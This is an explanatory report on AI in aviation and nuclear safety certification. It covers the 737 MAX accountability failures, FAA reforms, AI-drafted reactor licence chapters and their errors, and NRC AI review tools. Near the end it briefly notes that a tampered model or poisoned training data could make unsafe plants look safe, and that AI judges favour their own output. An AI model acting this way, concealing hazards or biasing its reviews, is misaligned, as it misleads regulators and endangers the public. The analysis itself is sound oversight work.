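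The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to compensate its airline customers, $500 million for the victims' families and only $243.6 million as a criminal penalty. In 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department later agreed to seek dismissal of the case in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and investments by Boeing. The judge dismissed it in November 2025, though he disagreed that this served the public interest.

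The company paid a great deal, but no court has held any individual criminally responsible for the 346 deaths. This is weak support for the idea that a named signer keeps a design safe. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved the more powerful MCAS. He told the House committee that he relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". A licensed engineer who seals a bridge is supposed to have direct control over the design. Teal did not have that control when he gave his approval, and he did not know three of the most important facts.

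A manager who approves an AI-generated flight-control system could easily be in the same position. Blame might be even harder to assign. In Boeing's case, investigators could find emails from people who had noticed the risks, but if an AI agent chose to use a single sensor and nobody asked why, there might be no one who had known about the risk. The company would still be liable, but individual accountability would mean little unless someone had to understand and approve that particular choice.

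### The 2020 law and the 737 MAX 7

The MAX did not fly passengers again until late 2020. During the retesting, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it unlawful to put undue pressure on delegated employees or to give them other work that conflicts with their certification duties (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The act also repealed parts of a 2018 law that had directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Manufacturers now have to disclose the workings and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, a description that closely fits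 MCAS.

The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* page describes changes to the agency's own practice as well, including delegating fewer tasks and setting up technical advisory boards. These boards may look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and check whether similar systems have caused trouble on other aircraft. Such checks depend on what a system does rather than how the manufacturer labels it, so they would also suit AI-generated designs well.

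The 737 MAX 7, a smaller version, was an early test of the stricter approach. The FAA (2026) approved it on 3 August 2026, after more than eight years. The agency had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. Before approval, Boeing had to update the flight-control software and the alerts, and redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption for the anti-ice system but withdrew the request in January 2024.

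The original MAX took about five years to certify, so certification has become slower. The MAX 7 doesn't show how much of the extra time was due to the law, because the grounding, the pandemic and the anti-ice redesign also caused delays. The redesign suggests that at least some of the extra time improved safety.

Boeing has regained some of its delegated authority. The FAA had stopped it from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that the FAA began returning this power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks, and let Boeing resume issuing them on 20 July 2026. The returned authority covers whether each aircraft matches the approved design, not whether the design is safe. On the design side, the inspector general's office still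 lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

### The case for going faster

Political pressure in 2026 mostly favours faster certification. In June, the FAA proposed changing its airliner rules to include exemptions and special conditions that it already grants often, so that manufacturers and officials don't have to renegotiate them for each project. The FAA expects this to save time and money while maintaining or improving safety. Many of the changes concern cabin features such as emergency lighting, lavatory fire protection and stretchers (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). At least one would add a protection, a device that stops pilots from moving a propeller aircraft's power lever below the safe range in flight.

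On 30 September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy warned that the US could fall behind China unless it shortened certification while keeping aviation safe. He also asked whether the long process discouraged companies from developing new aircraft. *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* (Ryan, 2026) notes that, besides the MAX 7, Boeing's 777X is more than five years behind its original schedule. Comments on the FAA's proposal closed on 24 September, and the agency has not given a date for a final rule.

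Congress is also considering the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which covers electric air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft. The bill would make the FAA publish expected timelines, improve the issue-paper process and write guidance on delegation, according to *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed a Senate committee on 22 July with three recorded votes against. Manufacturers complain that they can't tell which standards a novel design must meet. At a hearing in December 2025, the chair of a House subcommittee pointed out that no electric air taxi had yet received a type certificate.

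The reformers have a good argument that if certifying a new aircraft takes too long, manufacturers have a reason to keep modifying old ones, and the MAX supports this. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, traced the MAX crashes to the decision to update a half-century-old design. Routine paperwork also takes up time that specialists could spend examining new flight controls. The international reviewers themselves recommended asking whether the delegation process could be less bureaucratic, because bureaucracy can stifle communication.

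The June proposal fits this argument fairly well, since it mostly deals with questions the FAA has answered many times. Published timelines are riskier. They would help companies plan, but if officials treat them as deadlines, the FAA too will be under schedule pressure. The FAA could address this by restarting the timeline for a system whenever the manufacturer changes it significantly. Clearer rules on issue papers could improve safety or reduce it, depending on whether they would require one for a system like MCAS.

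### AI in aircraft and AI that designs them

FAA and European guidance on AI seems to be almost entirely about AI that runs inside aircraft or helps to manage air traffic. *Getting to trust AI* (Flaherty) describes an FAA framework that starts with low-risk uses, such as advising controllers on which runways to use, and a European approach to certifying neural networks. Both focus on an AI model that becomes part of a working system. Developers have to show that the training data were suitable, the training process was sound and the model still behaves properly on the aircraft's computer. The model no longer learns once it is in operation.

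Neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have published specific guidance for AI that designs a wing or writes a safety analysis. The manufacturer still has to show that the design meets certification requirements, whoever or whatever produced it, and existing standards already cover some design tools for aircraft electronics. But manufacturers seem to have no general duty to tell the regulator that AI wrote a piece of evidence. The guidance for AI inside aircraft would also be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model, because an aircraft maker usually can't inspect the model's training data.

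A more practical approach would be to require manufacturers to disclose AI use in safety-critical evidence, name the person who checked it, and keep each version of the design linked to its analysis. Regulators could then decide which work to examine more closely, such as an AI-written list of possible failures where no engineer had independently compiled one.

The FAA may soon use AI in its own certification work. On 19 November 2026, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency was exploring AI for purposes that include certifying new aviation technology (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). The agency already uses AI to help track spaceflights.

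AI could be very useful for comparing documents. A system that read every submission on the MAX might have flagged a limit given as 0.6 degrees in one place and 2.5 in another, provided Boeing had submitted both figures. But no reviewer, human or AI, can check a document against one it never received, and Boeing found no record of ever sharing with the FAA the internal documents that described the test pilot's 10-second response.

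## AI-written safety documents for nuclear reactors

Before building or running a commercial reactor in the US, a developer has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing that the plant will be safe. Applications often run to thousands of pages, and companies and government laboratories have started using AI to draft them. Developers don't test commercial reactors to the point of meltdown, so the written argument matters even more than it does for an aircraft wing.

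### What a licence application must show

The NRC asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be and how well the plant must perform. The applicant must give "reasonable assurance" that the plant adequately protects the public. British regulators use the term "safety case" for a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The closest American document is the safety analysis report.

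For example, suppose a reactor's main cooling pump stops. The engineers have to estimate how often that will happen, calculate how hot the fuel will get and identify the equipment that will stop it from overheating. The estimated frequency determines how strict the analysis must be. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes the thresholds in a new draft guide. For events expected at least once in 10,000 years of operation, the applicant has to use conservative methods and show that the plant's safety-grade equipment can cope. For rarer events, down to once in a million years, analysts can assume realistic conditions and also count ordinary equipment that the event leaves working. If a draft mistakenly gave the pump failure's frequency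 as once in 50,000 years instead of once in 5,000, the failure would get the more lenient treatment.

Writing the safety case is a check because it forces people to work out how the plant behaves. An engineer who has to explain how the reactor cools down without its main pump will look up where the backup pump gets its power, and may discover that both pumps depend on the same electrical cabinet. An AI system could describe each pump accurately from the design documents without anyone noticing that they share a cabinet. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that the documents are only a means of ensuring that the people responsible for the risks understand and control them.

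The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows that a written analysis isn't enough to prevent an accident. An earlier government study had rated that type of accident among the most probable, but the NRC had moved away from the study's methods. When several minor equipment failures combined, the operators misread the situation and deliberately shut off their most important safety system, and part of the core melted.

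### Two engineers with the same AI model

Since 1970, US rules (10 CFR 50, Appendix B, Criterion III) have required people other than the original designers to verify nuclear designs, though they can work for the same organisation. The verifiers can review the design, repeat the calculation using a different or simpler method, or run a suitable test.

Suppose one engineer asks an AI model to write the analysis of the pump failure, and a second engineer asks the same model whether the analysis is right. This seems to satisfy the wording of Criterion III, because two different people took part. But if the second engineer mostly accepts the model's answer, the check doesn't serve its purpose, because the model will probably repeat its own mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that even leading models from different companies share many errors.

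The rule arguably never required complete independence, since two engineers at one company may have had the same training and often use the same simulation program. But a conventional program calculates only what its user asks for, so a second engineer can check the inputs and question the assumptions. A language model may also supply the assumptions and the list of hazards. If both engineers rely on the model for these, neither has really verified the design.

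The second engineer could still use the same model without undermining the check. For example, the model could find the relevant drawings while the engineer estimates the fuel temperature by hand. Companies could record which parts of each verification relied on AI. The methods that Criterion III already lists would provide most of the protection, since a separate calculation or a physical test can expose an error that the model makes every time.

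### 208 pages in a day

Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar, produced a 208-page section of a reactor licence application in one day, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A team of people typically needs four to six weeks. The department ran the demonstration with Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories.

The Department of Energy can authorise experimental reactors itself, but it uses different documents from the NRC. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor from the department's format into the NRC's. This produced only chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Experts had written all the project documents that Gordian used, as well as step-by-step instructions to cite a source for everything and check its own work. Gordian could also consult federal regulations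 and the NRC's public archive.

Converting a document is easier than writing a safety case from scratch. People had already thought about the hazards, so using AI for the conversion removed less of the checking that happens when people write a safety case themselves. The conversion still required some judgement, because evidence that satisfies one agency may not answer another agency's question.

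An expert then reviewed the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reported that the output showed "quality, rigor, and depth" and that Gordian had identified gaps in its own information. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that a subject-matter expert had found the document consistent with "a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first numbered version of a document, which engineers normally expect to revise, so the finding means that the chapter was a respectable starting point, not that it was ready for the NRC.

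The reviewer also found that Gordian sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs at a pressure of 5 to 6 megapascals and must never exceed 7. If the document gives the operating range as 5 to 7, operators who follow it could have no safety margin left. Both numbers come from a genuine source, so a citation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The department has not published the number of errors or the hours the expert spent. If a careful check takes half an hour per page, 208 pages take 104 hours, or more than two and a half weeks for one person. Gordian would still save a lot of work, but the comparison of one day with six weeks leaves out the time needed for checking.

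The department next wants a tool that records and resolves discrepancies, and a scheme for grading confidence in Gordian's output. It also plans an AI "reviewing agent" to check documents against NRC guidance. In addition, it plans a pilot using approved safety analyses from willing companies, which will need a more secure computing system than the demonstration because the demonstration used only open-source documents.

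### A leak rate nearly twice the real limit

Idaho National Laboratory published much more about the errors in a similar trial. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The chapter described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside DOME, the laboratory's test facility for reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat.

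The containment building around the reactor may leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres of air per second in a pressure test. The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of its source documents. Under the draft's limit, a building that leaked 9,000 would pass when it should fail.

Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found that the tool had also added systems the reactor didn't have, including emergency core cooling and the use of boric acid to control the reaction. It gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times DOME's maximum. These details would be plausible in a document about another reactor, which makes them harder to spot than nonsense. Other faults were obvious, such as leftover instructions and fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents.

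The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, because the government's secure cloud had not yet approved a newer one. The team gave the same instructions for one section to two newer chatbots and scored all three results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Quality | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
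| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the correct leak rate. One section is a small sample, but the scores suggest that better models already avoid many of the cruder errors, and models have improved again since February. However, ChatGPT scored full marks for correctness while leaving out the system that shuts the reactor down in an emergency, and checking every sentence against its source would not have revealed the omission.

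The tool's settings also affected what it left out and what it added. It searches the source documents for relevant passages and writes from those. When the team told it to accept only the closest matches, the draft omitted the figures for wind and snow loads. When the team accepted loose matches, the draft included generic features of nuclear plants that might not apply to DOME. A reviewer who sees only the finished chapter can't tell which setting produced it, and the same settings can produce different text on another run.

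The analysts estimated that starting from the AI draft would halve the time it takes to write the document. They couldn't measure the saving because nobody wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison. Sinha Roy and colleagues present it as an advantage that the project team produced the draft without nuclear safety specialists. This could save scarce experts a lot of routine work. But if writing the document is meant to make the people responsible for the plant understand it, having non-specialists produce the draft is also a drawback.

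### TerraPower's AI checks

TerraPower is building Natrium, a sodium-cooled reactor and the first of its kind, in Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, said on a tour of the site in October, "We're using AI itself to check our plans, check our designs," according to Cowboy State Daily. He also called AI a fantastic tool for paperwork such as NRC permits if people use it carefully.

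Gates didn't say what the AI checks or how many faults it has found. If TerraPower's engineers verify each design as before and then run an AI check, the AI can only help, provided the engineers don't become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes. If the AI replaces one of the human checks, its error rate matters a great deal.

Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who built reference models that the NRC uses to evaluate Natrium, told the newspaper that AI might get a user 70% to 90% of the way. The expert still has to examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it. The rest may well contain most of the difficult questions, so it could take much more than 10% to 30% of the original effort.

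### AI on the regulator's side

The NRC delivered its own generative AI tool, SimplifAI, to staff in 2025. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* (Nakanishi) describes how the agency uses it when a company asks to run an existing reactor at higher power. Such a review can cover about 120 technical areas and involve 17 branches of the agency. The NRC wants to finish each one in less than 12 months.

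For project managers, SimplifAI summarises the application, prepares material for the first meeting and checks that the required elements are present. It also sorts the technical sections into three groups to help decide how much review they need, and gives a reason for each choice. For technical reviewers, the NRC is testing whether it can compare an application with earlier ones, extract the relevant licence conditions and find questions that reviewers have asked before. Nakanishi says a human must always stay in the loop, and the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* says the agency doesn't use AI as a substitute for professional judgement.

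Checking for missing sections is a good use of SimplifAI, since a person can easily confirm the result. Sorting sections by how much review they need is riskier. If SimplifAI marks a section on an unusual cooling system for light review, a person will still review it but may spend only an hour on it. A similar problem arose with the 737 MAX, when the FAA delegated safety analyses before key staff understood the system. The NRC could have a specialist read a random sample of the sections marked for light review and count how many needed closer review.

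Comparing new applications with old ones could also become less useful. Gordian can draw on the NRC's archive when it drafts a document, and SimplifAI compares documents with past applications and questions. An AI-written application may therefore resemble past ones even if its reactor differs from theirs in an important way. If the applicant's and regulator's tools run on the same language model, they could also miss the same hazard.

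Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said in June that AI was already shortening reviews, according to Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026). It's hard to tell how much of the saving comes from AI, because the NRC has changed other things too. Running reviews in parallel and managing them better had already cut up to eight months from the schedule for construction permits, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025).

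The estimated savings from some proposals are much larger. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) estimates that an AI-based process could cut review time by 65% and labour by up to 77%. The NRC also planned to pilot AI agents in 2026, according to its slides.

### Eighteen months to decide

The NRC is under pressure to use whatever time AI saves to approve reactors sooner. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to make a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. The limit applies even if the reactor uses a safety system that nobody has evaluated before.

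A firm deadline gives applicants certainty and discourages reviewers from asking questions that don't matter. But each round of questions and answers uses up part of the 18 months, so a reviewer who has a vague doubt in month 16 will find it harder to ask for another test. AI could help if it finds the missing information in month 1, and this is probably the best argument for the NRC's completeness checks.

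In July 2026 the NRC proposed 17 changes covering almost every stage of a plant's life. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* includes Appendix T, a new set of quality assurance rules, as an alternative to Appendix B. Only applicants copying a plant that has already operated could use Appendix T, and they couldn't change the design of the equipment it covers.

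Appendix T would keep the main protection in Criterion III, which requires people other than those who did the work to verify the design. It would also require companies to document and control any software they use to analyse or verify a design, throughout the software's life. That could be difficult with a commercial language model, because its provider can withdraw it. The government's cloud was due to retire GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, about a month after Idaho published its study.

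The bigger change is that Appendix T could end the NRC's oversight of suppliers to these plants. The agency argues that it will already have checked the design and manufacturing methods at the first plant. This is reasonable for a supplier that keeps making the same valve in the same way. But if that supplier starts using AI both to write its test procedures and to check them, the NRC may have no inspector there to ask whether the checking is independent of the writing. The company applying for the licence would still have to audit its suppliers.

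Another proposed change would let plant operators switch calculation methods without the NRC approval they now need, as long as they have an acceptable programme for testing their models and estimating the uncertainty. Operators might use this route to bring AI models trained on simulations into safety analysis, so the strictness of that programme would matter a lot.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the proposal overall. It considers Appendix T adequate and suggests that the NRC could also open it to first-of-a-kind plants, so that suppliers wouldn't need to run two quality programmes. But it warns that removing detailed requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities, and that such broad and rapid changes could contain contradictions. For example, "design basis event" would have one meaning in the new rule and another in an existing licensing method. A tool that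 mixes up limits and ranges could easily mix up these two meanings as well, and the old applications in the NRC's archive would become a poorer guide to the new rules.

The proposal is not yet final. NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

A narrower rule, finalised in October 2026, lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse analyses and test data from reactors in Energy and Defense Department programmes. Reusing good test data makes sense because a pump behaves the same whichever agency oversees it. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some military data may be classified. The NRC replied that nothing in the rule "allows the NRC to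 forego an independent review", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC also added a passage confirming that safety standards would stay the same.

The NRC has a clear legal duty to review independently, but it also needs people who can do it. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. The NRC hopes that SimplifAI will preserve some of the departing staff's knowledge. It can probably help new reviewers find questions their predecessors asked, but it is much less likely to give them the experience to recognise a new problem.

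### The case against AI drafting

Guerra and Khlaaf both support nuclear energy, but their organization, the AI Now Institute, wants the government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting altogether (*Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*). Besides arguing that writing produces understanding, they make three main objections.

The first is accuracy. They cite a test of short factual questions in which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. This evidence is dated, and it doesn't fit the task very well because the models had to answer from memory, whereas tools like Gordian work from source documents. The Idaho results are more relevant and show that an AI draft can contain serious errors and that newer models make fewer of them.

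The second objection is that checking an AI draft properly would take more work than writing the document. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a study in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. But that study tested tools from early 2025, and the Idaho analysts expected to save half their time. Neither figure settles the question, because neither comes from measuring how long it takes to find the subtle errors in a safety document.

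Third, AI changes the expert's job in a way that may make failure more likely. Guerra and Khlaaf draw on a 2025 NASA literature review by Graydon and Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can appropriately generate safety arguments. They also found no study of how automation affects the people who supervise it, and they doubted that training a model on more safety documents would help it find new reasons why an argument might be wrong. This objection seems stronger than the first two because it doesn't depend on how many errors a particular model makes. Even if a 208-page document is fluent and mostly correct, the expert has to stay suspicious throughout.

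The AI Now Institute also warns that a saboteur could tamper with a model or its training data to make it write documents that present an unsafe plant as safe.

Developers answer that people remain in charge. Microsoft's Nelli Babayan told Reuters that the company's drafts are "created for human refinement", according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear AI script*. The Department of Energy says that in its approach, experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Its spokesperson also argued that Gordian can find inconsistencies that several rounds of human review might miss. That's plausible, because people are bad at checking that a number stays the same across hundreds of pages.

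These answers deal with errors in the document better than with engineers' loss of understanding. An engineer can correct every wrong figure in a draft and still not know why the backup pump needs its own power supply. A company could reduce this risk by having its engineers do the hazard analysis before AI writes it up. The NRC could test the engineers' understanding by asking them to explain an accident sequence in person, without the document or the AI.

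### When AI reviews AI-written work

The department's planned reviewing agent would use AI to check an AI-written draft. The Idaho tool already had review agents, but its draft still contained leftover instructions and invented systems. This is weak evidence against AI review, because the agents ran on an old model and the feature for checking the whole document wasn't working.

A reviewing agent may also be biased towards AI-written text. Studies have found that language models used as judges tend to rate their own output higher than text that people consider equally good. If a reviewing agent has the same bias, it could approve an AI-written argument and object to an equally good one from an engineer. Companies that want quick approval would then have a reason to let AI write the final version.

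Judging ordinary text is different from reviewing a safety case, and the finding probably applies to some parts of a safety document more than others. To check a leak rate, an agent only has to find the original figure and compare the two, so a preference for its own style shouldn't matter much. That preference could matter a lot when the agent judges whether a list of possible accidents is complete or whether an argument is convincing, because those judgements are more subjective and there is usually no correct answer to check them against.

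The department could measure how well the agent finds faults before relying on it. Experts could plant 50 faults in Gordian's documents, including wrong figures, limits presented as operating ranges and omitted hazards, and count how many the agent finds. If it found 45, its true detection rate for faults like these would probably be between 78% and 97%. The experts should also report the results for omitted hazards separately, because an agent that finds every wrong figure could get a high overall score and still miss most of the omitted hazards.
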